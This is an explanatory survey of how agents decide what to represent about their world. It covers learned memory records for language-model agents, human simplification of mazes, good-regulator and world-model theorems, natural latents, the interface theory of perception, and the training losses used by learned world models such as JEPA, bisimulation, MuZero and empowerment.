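A short computer program writes each record from the previous record, the last action and the new observation, then discards the rest. The researchers searched for good programs using a form of artificial evolution. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which also served as the agent, proposed changes to a program or combined two programs. The researchers then tested the new program on practice tasks. If it failed, the model compared the attempt with one that had used the full transcript, looked for missing information and repaired the program, up to three times.

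They ran a separate search for each of ten families of tasks, six from ALFWorld, a household simulated in text, and four from ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science exercises. These are some of the results on tasks held back from the search:

| Task family | Success: full transcript → record | Tokens per step: full transcript → record |
|---|---|---|
| Find an object and put it somewhere | 100% → 96% | 281 → 82 |
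| Heat an object and put it somewhere | 74% → 85% | 555 → 172 |
| Cool an object and put it somewhere | 76% → 74% | 561 → 167 |
| Put away two objects | 90% → 86% | 430 → 402 |
| Classify living things | 50% → 44% | 395 → 169 |
| Study forces | 42% → 75% | 394 → 412 |

The success rates for individual families are unreliable because each family had only 12 to 47 test tasks. The apparent gain on forces is an accident, since that program kept the last 40 steps and episodes ended after 40 steps, which gave the agent the same information as the full transcript. In three runs with the full transcript, the agent scored 42%, 92% and 58% on forces. Over all 254 test tasks and three runs, the average success rate was 81.9% with the records and 80.2% with full transcripts, a difference that chance could easily explain.

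When the researchers cut the transcript to its most recent steps, making it about as long as the record, success fell to 71.9%. The difference was largest in the task of finding an object, where the record lists the places already searched, including any cupboard the agent opened too long ago to appear in the shortened transcript.

The record saves more tokens on longer tasks. On BabyAI, a simulation with nine rooms and up to 576 steps, the full transcript reached 27,500 tokens per step, while the record stayed at about 250. The researchers found no significant difference in success, but with 50 test episodes they could easily have missed a modest one.

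They also hid parts of the record from the agent to find out which it needed. Hiding the notes on progress lowered the success rate by 36 percentage points, while hiding the goal made no difference, since the instructions already contained it. How often an agent mentions a detail is a poor guide to whether it needs that detail. In a task that involved cleaning an object, the agent never mentioned the note saying which objects were already clean, but its success rate fell from 73% to 4% when the researchers hid that note. It found the object, picked it up and kept cleaning it until time ran out.

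The records were made to suit one agent and might leave out something another needs. When the researchers gave the ALFWorld records unchanged to a different model, Qwen-3.5-397B, its overall success rate was 1.5 points lower than with full transcripts, which could be chance. Its success rate at examining an object under a lamp dropped from 95% to 84%, but with only 19 test tasks, that is about two more failures.

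### How people simplify a maze

A person planning a route can't run an evolutionary search first, and often faces a new problem. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) propose in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* that people still choose which details to represent by weighing the mental effort each takes against its usefulness for planning. They call a simplified version of a problem a *construal*, and their theory *value-guided construal*.

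Their example is somebody moving a coffee table across a living room. A construal might include the table and leave out the couch. The mover then makes a plan that would work perfectly in a room without a couch, carries it out in the real room and trips. The theory judges a construal by how well its plan works in the real room, minus a charge for each item represented:

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|.

VOR is the value of representation, c is the construal, π_c is the best plan in the simplified problem, U is the utility of that plan in the real problem, and |c| is the number of items in c. This is the same trade-off as in rate-distortion, except that it counts items instead of bits and a new construal is chosen for each problem.

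Ho and colleagues tested the theory with mazes on a computer screen. Each maze in the first experiment was an 11-by-11 grid with a fixed cross-shaped wall in the middle and seven blue obstacles that changed from maze to maze. Participants used the arrow keys to move a dot to a goal. The model applies the same penalty for representing an obstacle as for taking one extra step, so an obstacle that blocks the obvious route is worth representing, but one in a corner where nobody would go is not. Because people are not perfectly consistent, the model chooses better construals more often, but not always, which gives each obstacle a probability of being represented.

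After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The 161 people analysed, who each solved 12 mazes, were more aware of the obstacles to which the model gave a high probability. The same held for another 162 people, who had to plan in advance because the obstacles became invisible after their first step.

People may misreport what they were aware of, and they may simply notice whatever lies near their path. A third experiment, with 156 people, therefore used four mazes with obstacles that mattered for choosing a route but were far from the best route. Half the participants then saw two locations and had to say which had held an obstacle. They were more accurate and more confident about the obstacles that the model predicted they would represent, including the distant ones.

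Two control experiments tested whether looking at the maze or moving through it was enough to produce this pattern. In one, new participants looked at the same pictures for as long as the original participants had, while waiting for a red dot to appear. In the other, they followed a trail of crumbs along an original participant's path, so they made the same moves without planning them. What these participants remembered did not fully account for what the planners remembered, and the model's predictions explained some of the rest.

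In two further experiments, 346 people had to move the mouse over hidden obstacles to reveal them before setting off. They were more likely to reveal the obstacles that were relevant according to the theory, and looked at them for longer. These measurements are better evidence about planning than memory is, because they show what people inspected while still deciding.

The researchers compared their model, value-guided construal, with ten other predictors. Two came from *heuristic search*, in which a planner represents the whole maze but explores only promising routes, and might remember some obstacles merely because it came across them along the way. Two came from theories about which places a traveller is likely to visit or use as subgoals. The rest were distances, such as how far an obstacle was from the start, the goal or the path. The experiments produced nine measures, and on each of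 them, removing value-guided construal from the combined model worsened the fit the most or second most. No other predictor did as well across all nine.

How closely people matched the theory varied a lot. Ho and colleagues also built a version that can change its construal during planning, and adjusted its settings to fit each measure. In the third experiment, it accounted for 87% of the differences between obstacles in how accurately people remembered them. It accounted for 53% of the differences in how aware people were of them in the first experiment, and 30% of the differences in how long people inspected them in the first set of mouse mazes.

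### Finding a good simplification without solving the problem first

The theory seems to give people more work. To find the best construal of a maze with seven obstacles, Ho and colleagues listed all 128 subsets of the obstacles, found the best plan for each and tested every plan in the full maze. One subset contains all seven obstacles, so a person who did this would solve the original problem and 127 others they didn't need to solve. With thirty obstacles there would be over a billion subsets.

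Ho and colleagues reply that their procedure works out what an ideal planner with limited capacity would represent, so that they can compare people with that standard. They don't mean it to describe what happens in anyone's head, and they leave the question of how people come close to the ideal for later research. This answers the objection as it applies to the data, since people's memories can match the ideal whatever process produces them. But the theory is also supposed to help explain why human planning is so efficient, and it can do that only if finding a simplification takes less effort than using it saves.

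One way to achieve this is to find a simplification once and use it many times. Finding the records for language-model agents took 5,948 practice episodes across the ten families of tasks, which would be far too many for a single task but may be reasonable for thousands. Abel and colleagues spread the work differently, by relying on an expert who has already solved the problem. Neither approach suits a participant who sees a new maze on every trial.

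Another way is to start with a quick guess about what matters. da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, suggest that visual attention provides this guess. Psychologists often compare attention to a spotlight, which covers a patch of the visual field and takes in whatever is there. If attention selects what goes into a construal, people should represent some irrelevant obstacles merely because they are close to relevant ones.

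Da Silva Castanheira, Shea and Fleming (2025), in *How attention shapes simplified mental representations for planning*, reanalysed two of Ho and colleagues' experiments. They found that participants who were aware of one obstacle tended to be aware of its nearest neighbours too, and less aware of the obstacles furthest away. This remained true after they accounted for how relevant each obstacle was. They found the same pattern in a new laboratory eye-tracking experiment with 35 people.

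People's awareness also came closer to the ideal when the relevant obstacles were all on the left or all on the right. Earlier studies had found that people can direct their attention to one half of the visual field, which would make such mazes easier to simplify. Mazes whose relevant obstacles were all at the top or all at the bottom showed no consistent effect.

The researchers built attention into the theory by replacing each obstacle's probability with a weighted average over the obstacles within three squares of it. The revised model predicted awareness better in all three datasets, but in the new experiment the improvement came only from mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides. When the relevant obstacles were on one side, the original model fitted better.

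The spotlight also varied from person to person. People whose awareness spilled over most to neighbouring obstacles tended to have sparser representations, with a sharper divide between the obstacles they noticed and the ones they missed. Some people concentrated on one side of the maze whether or not that was useful. In three mazes, participants on average favoured the wrong side, an error we would expect if they guessed which side mattered before working out the route.

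It is less clear that a construal closer to the ideal helps people solve a maze. In the new experiment, participants were faster when the relevant obstacles were on one side, but they were also faster on trials where their awareness departed further from the original model's predictions. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues think that other influences, such as the maze's layout, affect both awareness and speed. The task was also too easy for a better simplification to make much difference, since participants solved 95% of the mazes in under 20 seconds by a route close to the shortest.

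## How the range of goals sets the detail an agent needs

An agent with only one task can manage with very little information. The forager who always harvests doesn't need to look at the bush. An agent that might have to do many different things needs to know more about its surroundings, and several theorems address how much more.

### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is anything that keeps a quantity steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates. Two things are isomorphic if their parts and relations correspond one to one, like a chess game on a board and the same game on a screen.

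They proved a more modest result. In their set-up, the regulator observes the system's state and responds, and the state and response together determine the outcome. A regulator succeeds by making the outcome as predictable as possible, so a heater that kept a room at exactly 5 degrees all year would count as perfect.

Suppose the heater keeps the room at 20 degrees on most days, but on mild days it switches on or off at random, and the room ends up at 23 if it's on or 20 if it's off. Staying off on every mild day would make the temperature more predictable, so the random heater can't be the best one. In general, a best regulator can give two different responses to the same state only if they lead to the same outcome, in which case the simplest best regulator uses just one of them. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always gives the same response to the same state.

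Conant and Ashby call this rule, which assigns a response to each state, a model of the system. By their standard, the forager who follows the rule "always harvest" has a model of the bush, even though the rule treats full and stripped bushes alike. John Wentworth complains in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that their paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". Another commentary, *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, calls the main result correct but trivial.

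*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about every good regulator by changing what counts as a model. In the paper, an agent is a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and its environment stay within acceptable limits forever, such as a room temperature between 19 and 25 degrees. An observer can then treat each internal state of the agent as a belief about which states the environment might be in, and these beliefs will change consistently as the agent's sensors receive new input.

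The beliefs depend partly on the observer, who decides what the agent's goal is and how to interpret its states. They can also be trivial, such as an unchanging belief that anything is possible. Virgo and colleagues use this to explain how simple robots and simulated creatures can do their jobs with no apparent model of anything. Good performance at a single task is therefore weak evidence that an agent represents much of its world.

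### Many tasks and a small memory

In Wentworth's repair, the agent has more possible tasks and less memory. It observes the system and stores a record before it learns which task to perform, and must then act using only that record.

Suppose the forager passes the bush in the morning and writes a note, and somebody assigns an errand in the afternoon. The details the note needs depend on which errands might come up.

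| Possible errands | What the note must record | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest the bush | Nothing | 0 |
| Harvest, or tell a neighbour whether there are berries | Fullness | 1 |
| Harvest, or tell a dyer whether the leaves are red | Leaf colour | 1 |
| Any of the three | Fullness and leaf colour | 2 |

If the forager sees the bush only at dusk, it may have to record odds, such as a 70% chance that the bush is full. It needs to distinguish 70% from 60% only if one of its tasks depends on the difference, such as a bet worth taking only above 65%. Wentworth's result applies when the tasks are so varied that any two different sets of odds call for different actions in at least one task. The smallest record that allows the best performance on every task then contains exactly the odds of each possible state, given what the agent observed. Once the agent has worked out these odds, it can discard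 everything else it observed, such as the colour of the sky.

A forager with limited memory and several possible errands has to reconstruct the condition of the system, which is much closer to what people normally mean by a model. As Wentworth puts it, an information bottleneck can force the use of a model. If the forager had unlimited memory, it could store the whole scene and interpret it later, and if it had only one errand, it could store just the answer.

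### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

Wentworth's agent has to record the state of the system, but planning also requires knowing how actions change that state. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its actions change the state. They define a *world model* as an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

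The environment has a finite number of states and no rewards. Instead, the agent gets a goal made up of subgoals to achieve in order, such as "get to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". The number of subgoals is the goal's *depth*, n. A goal can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent's *failure rate*, δ, limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, then for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 90% of the best achievable.

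The proof uses these either-or goals to extract P from the agent's choices. Suppose a lever opens a gate with a probability of 30%, and an outsider wants to learn this probability from the agent. The outsider gives the agent the goal of either pressing the left button and then having the gate open at most k times in ten pulls, or pressing the right button and then having it open more than k times. The agent must commit to one option by pressing its button before pulling the lever, and a perfect agent picks the likelier one.

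| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Button pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The agent switches buttons at k = 3, so the outsider estimates that the gate opens with probability 0.3. The estimate is less precise when the agent is less reliable. With a failure rate of 0.5, an agent can choose an option that is only half as likely to succeed as the other, so it might switch between k = 2 and k = 4, and the estimate could range from 0.2 to 0.4. Without looking inside the agent, the outsider can build a complete world model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state.

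Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each attempt at the lever uses two subgoals and the button uses one, so a depth of 51 allows 25 attempts. For a perfect agent (δ = 0) and a gate that opens half the time, the error bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.1, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 gives the same bound at about ten times the depth.

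### Rare events and short-sighted agents

For an event with a probability of 1%, the same formula gives an error of up to about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so an estimate of zero would be well within the bound. The bound is loose, because with 25 attempts a perfect agent's switching point always gives an estimate within 0.04 of the truth. But that is still four times the rare event's probability. A perfect agent presses the same buttons for every k whether the gate never opens or opens 2% of the time, because in either case the most likely result of 25 pulls is that the gate stays shut. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with a limited depth or an imperfect success rate may not need to learn some rare transitions.

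Rare events can still matter. If a ferry has a 1% chance of being cancelled on each trip, a courier who makes 25 trips has a 22% chance of at least one cancellation. Suppose the courier must make all 25 deliveries on time, and a slower road would guarantee success. An agent that believed the ferry was never cancelled would take the ferry and succeed 78% of the time. That is enough if the allowed failure rate is 25%, so the theorem can't guarantee that an agent meeting that standard knows about cancellations.

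At the other extreme are *myopic* agents, which only have to bring about a desired state on the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic agent's choices reveal nothing about the size of any probability. A traveller choosing between two buses, for example, only needs to know which is more likely to come on time, and would make the same choice at 90% against 80% as at 20% against 10%. If the buses were equally reliable, either choice would be perfect, however reliable they were. The proof uses a world like this, where every action has the same effect.

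Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of their extraction procedure on agents that had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals that allowed up to 50 attempts, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. However, the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit world model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that an outsider can recover a model from an agent's choices, but not that an agent built without a model would learn one.

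### How much the theorem assumes

The theorem requires the agent to see the full state of its world and to choose without randomness. The probabilities must stay fixed, and every state must be reachable from every other, so nothing the agent does is irreversible. The theorem establishes only that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model. Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent plans with that information or knows it in any deeper sense.

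*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of these assumptions. Agents that choose at random still reveal the probabilities if their failure rate is below one half. An agent with a failure rate of exactly one half could choose between the two buttons by coin toss every time and reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The outsider can ask the agent to choose between r openings in a row and s failures in a row, instead of using goals that count openings in a fixed number of pulls. The probabilities of these two outcomes are P^r and (1 − P)^s, so the agent's choices for different values of r and s narrow down P.

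The extension to agents that can't see the full state is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same. The goals have no deadline, so an agent can wander at random until it reaches the lever and pulls it often enough. The only decision it has to make with any knowledge is which button to press at the start, and that requires knowing P. It might then achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent that always saw the same thing could be perfect without knowing any of the probabilities.

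Competence across all goals is also a demanding requirement. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) study a common type of agent, which acts without randomness and considers only the present state and the goal. They prove that unless such an agent is perfect, it cannot keep its failure rate below any fixed level short of 100% as goals get deeper. They therefore test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. An agent that shops online may depend on a few steps, such as logging in and submitting the order, and can be wrong about much of the rest of the website without harm. Their procedure checks the agent against the true probability of each transition, so it only works if that probability is already known.

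All of these theorems take the list of states as given. Suppose the forager's bush regrows, so that every state can recur. If a goal can specify red leaves, the forager has to learn how leaves change colour. If all the goals concern berries, and leaf colour doesn't affect the berries, the two states "full" and "stripped" form a complete environment, and the theorem requires the forager to know only that environment. The content of the goals determines which distinctions the world model must include, while their depth and the agent's success rate determine how accurate it must be. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes a similar point, that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment.

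Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. They base this on earlier work by Richens and Everitt and on cases like that of a lamp whose light and warmth always change together. An agent can pursue any goal involving the light and warmth without knowing whether one causes the other, but it would need that knowledge if somebody put a shade over the lamp.

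### Would different agents choose the same abstractions?

If agents with enough goals all need detailed models, they might also divide the world in the same way. Everyday language suggests that people do. A baby can learn a word from a handful of examples, which would be very hard if it had no idea beforehand which things were likely to have names. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions that guarantee this kind of agreement.

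A *latent* variable is one that is not observed directly but that a model uses to explain observations. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different latents. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out the value of hers, whatever latent he uses. For this, her latent must satisfy two conditions.

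*Mediation* means that the latent accounts for everything the parts have in common. If a gas has settled to an even temperature and Alice knows that temperature, she learns nothing more about the molecules in one region from the positions and speeds of those in a distant region. *Redundancy* means that each part is enough to work out the latent. Alice can calculate the temperature from the molecules in either region. A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*.

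Translation is possible because the temperature can be worked out from either region, so the regions share that information. Bob's latent has to mediate between them, so it must account for all the information they share, including the temperature. Redundancy is also necessary if translation is to work for any latent Bob might choose. He could use the complete state of either region, because each accounts for everything they share, and Alice's latent can be worked out from each of these only if it satisfies redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the result still holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

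Many useful variables fail one condition or the other. If two people each roll the same loaded die ten times, the die's bias mediates between their results, but ten rolls aren't enough to determine the bias. With a million rolls each, the bias would be very nearly a natural latent. In a photograph of a bicycle, any patch of paintwork shows the bicycle's colour, but the lighting may also affect all the patches, and then colour alone doesn't mediate between them. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that some systems have no natural latent.

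This is the strongest case for shared abstractions, since it makes no assumptions about how Alice and Bob think. But it assumes that they make the same full predictions about the same parts of the world, and an agent that only has to act may not make them. The forager who always harvests predicts nothing, so it has no latent to translate. The theorem also doesn't require that a natural latent be useful. For example, the temperature of a gas doesn't help somebody who only needs to know whether the gas is poisonous.

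### Agents that want different information

If goals can vary without restriction, no way of simplifying the world is favoured, because every way of merging states is ideal for some goal. This is true even of an odd grouping that puts Tuesdays and left-handed people's birthdays in one group and all other days in the other. For an agent rewarded only for naming the right group, that grouping is the best possible two-part summary.

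For any goal, a summary that distinguishes everything another one does, and more, is at least as useful if the extra detail takes no additional resources. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the 1950s that if neither of two summaries can be computed from the other, even with some randomness added, then some agent prefers the first and some other agent prefers the second. Agents disagree only when space is short, because an agent that can store a different record for every situation, or for every action it might take, never has to leave out anything it needs.

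Even agents that agree on the best summary of one size may all switch to an unrelated summary when a slightly larger one is allowed. Suppose a helper draws one of six cards: a jack, queen or king in either red or black. A player can win 10 pounds by naming the card's colour or 12 pounds by naming its rank, but can't try both. The two agree on a code beforehand, and the helper can then send one signal.

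| Signals available | Average win if they encode colour | Average win if they encode rank |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | £10 | £8 |
| 3 | £10 | £12 |

With two signals, a code for rank can't separate all three ranks, so the player would name the rank correctly only two times in three, and it is better to signal the colour. With three signals, it is better to signal the rank and ignore the colour. The same switch happens for any players whose prize for rank is more than 1 but less than 1.5 times their prize for colour. These players all agree on the best summary at each size, but the two summaries share no information, because a card's colour gives no clue to its rank. A small mind's concepts may therefore not be a rougher version of a larger mind's, even if both have the same goals.

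### Does perception show the world as it is?

The same question arises for animals, whose senses evolved because they helped them survive and reproduce. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015) argue in *The Interface Theory of Perception* that evolution doesn't favour senses for being accurate. They compare perception to a computer desktop. A file may appear as a blue rectangle in the corner of the screen, but the file isn't blue, rectangular or in the corner. The icon is useful because it hides the computer's inner workings. They also cite male Australian jewel beetles, which tried to mate with discarded beer bottles because the bottles were brown and shiny, like female beetles. In their evolutionary simulations, creatures that perceived the true quantity of a resource went extinct when competing with creatures that perceived only how much it would benefit them.

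For example, suppose an animal visits salt licks that are equally likely to have a low, medium or high concentration of salt. Using a lick with the right concentration for the animal's purpose is worth 3, using one with the wrong concentration is worth −1, and moving on is worth 0. For food, the right concentration is medium. The animal's senses can sort licks into only two kinds.

| What the senses separate | Average payoff for food | Average payoff for killing parasites |
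|---|---|---|
| Medium from the rest | 1 | 0.67 |
| Low from the rest | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| High from the rest | 0.67 | 1 |
| All three levels | 1 | 1 |

An animal that uses salt only for food does best if its senses separate medium concentrations from the rest. Low and high concentrations then seem the same to it, even though they are the furthest apart. If its senses preserved the true order, by separating either low or high concentrations from the rest, it would gain a third less.

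Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) reply in *Flexible Goals Require That Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* that animals rarely have just one use for what they see. Someone may want a stick for firewood on one occasion and as a weapon on another, though it looks much the same both times. Suppose the animal also uses licks with a high concentration to kill parasites. Each purpose needs only two categories, but no pair of categories is best for both. To serve both purposes fully, the animal's senses have to distinguish all three levels. In Berke and colleagues' own simulations, the difference between senses tuned to usefulness and senses tuned to truth disappeared as the number of independent goals increased.

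The reply holds only if the animal can't retune its senses whenever its purpose changes. If it could, two categories at a time would always be enough. People can do something like this. Ho and colleagues found that participants represented different obstacles depending on which ones mattered for the maze in front of them. But the participants could see every obstacle, so their eyes still had to supply enough detail for any maze, even if their plans used only part of it.

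An animal can have the right number of categories without seeing the world as it is. The animal could experience low, medium and high concentrations as three unrelated flavours and do just as well, so Hoffman and colleagues could accept the example and still call its senses an interface. Goals that depend on the order of the levels, such as finding a saltier lick than the current one, give the animal a reason to represent the order too. But however many goals it has, it has no reason to represent differences that affect none of them. For example, many flowers have ultraviolet markings that guide bees to nectar, but people can't see these markings and have seldom needed to.

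## What learned world models leave out

For the forager's problem, somebody wrote down the states and rules by hand and could then decide which details to drop. Many artificial agents have to learn a world model from raw observations such as video. They do this with a neural network, a program containing up to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to lower a score called the *loss*. The network's summary of the scene tends to keep details that help lower the loss and may omit others, so the choice of loss strongly affects what the agent will know.

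Suppose a robot has to put cups in a cupboard, in a kitchen with patterned wallpaper and a television playing. Four common kinds of training loss put the most weight on different parts of this scene.

| What the network predicts | What it has to keep | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| The next picture | Anything that fills much of the picture, including the television | Misses small but important objects |
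| Its own summary of the next picture | Anything easy to predict, which can include the wallpaper | Keeps the background and neglects what moves |
| Rewards, values and good actions | Whatever affects the reward for cups | Misjudges unfamiliar behaviour and other goals |
| Which of the robot's skills led to an outcome | Whatever the robot can move, and whatever affects its movements | Can drop something that affects only the reward |

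Kim orders existing methods similarly, from those most faithful to the observations to those that keep only what a task requires. Kim argues that this order is not a ranking of quality, because each method suits a different use.

### Predicting pictures and predicting summaries

The most direct approach is to predict the next picture and compare it with the real one:

loss = average of (predicted pixel − actual pixel)².

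This formula treats all pixels alike. On a 64-by-64-pixel video game screen, a 2-by-2-pixel ball covers 4 of 4,096 pixels. A network that leaves out the ball can still get 99.9% of the pixels right, even if the goal of the game is to hit the ball. According to *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023), predicting images accurately takes large, carefully designed networks, which use much of their capacity on details irrelevant to the task. But Kim notes that reconstruction can help when an agent needs to know the geometry of a scene.

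*Joint-embedding* models, such as V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel, don't predict pixels. An encoder f turns each picture o into a list of numbers, and a predictor T uses the current list and the action a to predict the next list. The loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the encoder's actual output:

‖T(f(oₜ), aₜ) − f(oₜ₊₁)‖².

A television showing unpredictable programmes would raise this loss, so the encoder does better by ignoring the television. But the network also produces the target it has to predict, so it can reach zero loss if the encoder turns every picture into the same list of numbers. Researchers call this *collapse* and usually add terms to the loss to prevent it.

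A partial version of the same problem is harder to prevent. Different kitchens have different wallpaper, so an encoder that records only the wallpaper doesn't give every picture the same list, but the wallpaper in any one kitchen never changes, so it is trivial to predict. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) calls such details "slow features" and shows that they can make planning fragile. The researchers tested DINO-WM, a world model that uses an existing encoder trained on a large collection of images. In a simulated maze, it reached the goal in 80% of trials with the usual background but in only 48% with a strong colour gradient in the background, although the walls and the way the agent moved were the same.

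One attempt to solve this combines joint embedding with bisimulation. A second encoder shrinks the summary of each patch of the picture from 384 numbers to 32. An extra term in the loss compares pairs of recorded situations and pushes the distance between their summaries towards γ times the distance between their predicted next summaries. Situations with similar futures should then have similar summaries, whatever the background.

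The usual bisimulation metric also includes the difference in rewards. Toso and colleagues dropped rewards so that one model could serve many goals, but this makes collapse a bigger problem. Without rewards, putting every situation in a single group passes the bisimulation test, because every action then leads to that group with certainty. The information the model keeps therefore depends heavily on the terms that prevent collapse. The original summaries varied most along a direction that mainly reflected the background, so the researchers required the new summaries to keep some variation in the other directions. This would backfire with an encoder whose main direction reflected the cups.

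These are the success rates, with the last column averaged over four changes of background and one test with moving dots. *Domain randomisation* means changing the backgrounds of some of the training pictures.

| Task | Model | Usual scene | Changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | DINO-WM | 80% | 63% |
| Maze | DINO-WM with domain randomisation | 82% | 76% |
| Maze | With bisimulation | 78% | 80% |
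| Pushing a block | DINO-WM | 48% | 25% |
| Pushing a block | With bisimulation | 36% | 33% |

The combined model kept most of its performance when the scene changed. It did worse than DINO-WM at pushing a block in the usual scene, though with 50 trials per condition the difference could be due to chance. It also depends on the pretrained encoder. With an encoder trained from scratch by the same method, success in the maze fell by an average of 29% in the changed scenes.

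### Keeping only what predicts reward

A model can forecast a camera's pictures perfectly and still cost a driver a parking fine, so some researchers train models to predict rewards instead of observations. MuZero, a program that plays go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, uses a model that doesn't have to predict the board at all. The model starts from a summary of the current position and imagines several moves ahead. Its loss for each imagined step is

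error in the reward + error in the value + error in the policy.

MuZero plans with a *tree search*, which tries many sequences of actions in the model and concentrates on the promising ones. A learned policy suggests which actions to try first, and the search provides the target for training that policy.

The theory behind this is *value equivalence*, which Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2020. A model is value equivalent to the world, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of value functions V, if

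(expected reward + γ × expected V of the next state)

is the same in the model as in the world for every policy and every V in the sets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a model as deliberately misspecified, because it can be wrong about observations as long as it is right about value.

A model can be exact for the agent's current policy and still lead the agent to a worse one. Suppose the forager's model is right about harvesting but wrongly predicts that a full bush stays full after a nibble. The model is value equivalent for the policy "always harvest", because this policy never nibbles. But a planner using the model would predict a reward of 1 from every nibble forever, which is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, and would therefore nibble. A model that is right about every deterministic policy avoids this error, but MuZero learns only from games played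 with policies it has already used.

He and colleagues tested how much this matters in three simulated environments with no randomness. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout. They then compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with those the simulator gave.

The predictions were very accurate for the next few steps, but errors grew with the number of steps, even when the agent behaved as usual. They were also larger for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training misjudged the better policies that the same agents developed later. An agent whose model undervalues a good policy is unlikely to find that policy by planning.

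He and colleagues also tested the models in planning. MuZero normally uses a separate value network to judge the positions at the end of its search. To isolate the model's contribution, the researchers replaced this network with random play inside the model. When they also removed the learned policy's suggestions, the search had some success in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the suggestions, planning improved on the learned policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but much less than planning with the real simulator did. Planning with the learned model brought no improvement in Breakout. The suggestions seem to help partly by keeping the search close to familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate.

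This test was demanding because the search looked up to 128 steps ahead in Lunar Lander, while training had unrolled the model for only 10. Unmodified MuZero, with its value network, did much better than its learned policy alone. The experiment shows that a loss designed for value equivalence can produce a model that isn't value equivalent, but not that MuZero plans badly in normal use.

Later versions of MuZero mostly address other problems. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists versions for games of chance, large or continuous sets of actions, and more efficient search. Like MuZero, *MuDreamer* (2024) learns from images by predicting future rewards instead of pixels, and it can handle continuous actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory book, still cites He and colleagues' work and warns that MuZero's model may be unreliable for policies very different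 from the current one. He and colleagues suggest that predicting observations might generalise better when data are scarce, because a picture gives the network more to learn from than a reward does.

### Keeping what the agent can influence

If a robot learns only from rewards for moving cups, its model may leave out the plates, and the robot will have to learn about them from scratch when somebody asks for a plate. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, study a way of deciding what to keep without any rewards. Their agent maximises its *empowerment*, the amount of influence it has over its future:

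E(s₀) = max I(Z; S⁺ | s₀).

Here s₀ is the starting state, Z is the skill the agent chooses (a policy such as "go through the left door"), and S⁺ is a state it reaches later. I is again the mutual information, here the number of bits S⁺ provides about the skill. The agent maximizes this number by choosing how often to use each skill.

For example, an agent in a room with four doors that lead to four different places has an empowerment of two bits. If two of the doors lead to the same corridor, there are only three distinguishable outcomes, and the empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A television in the room does not change the empowerment, because the programme does not depend on which door the agent takes.

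In practice, a network learns to predict the skill z from the starting state s₀ and the outcome s⁺. Its loss is −log q(z | s₀, s⁺), where q is the probability it assigns to the skill the agent used. Its summaries of the two states only need to contain what helps with this prediction.

Bastankhah and colleagues divide the features of a state into three kinds. For someone sailing a boat, the boat's position is controllable. The wind isn't, but it affects where the boat can go. The pattern of the clouds, let's suppose, can't be controlled and doesn't affect where the boat can go. The researchers prove that an agent can achieve maximum empowerment while ignoring features of the third kind. Reacting to the clouds wouldn't let the sailor reach any new set of destinations. If the agent also uses no more information than it needs, its summaries leave out the clouds too.

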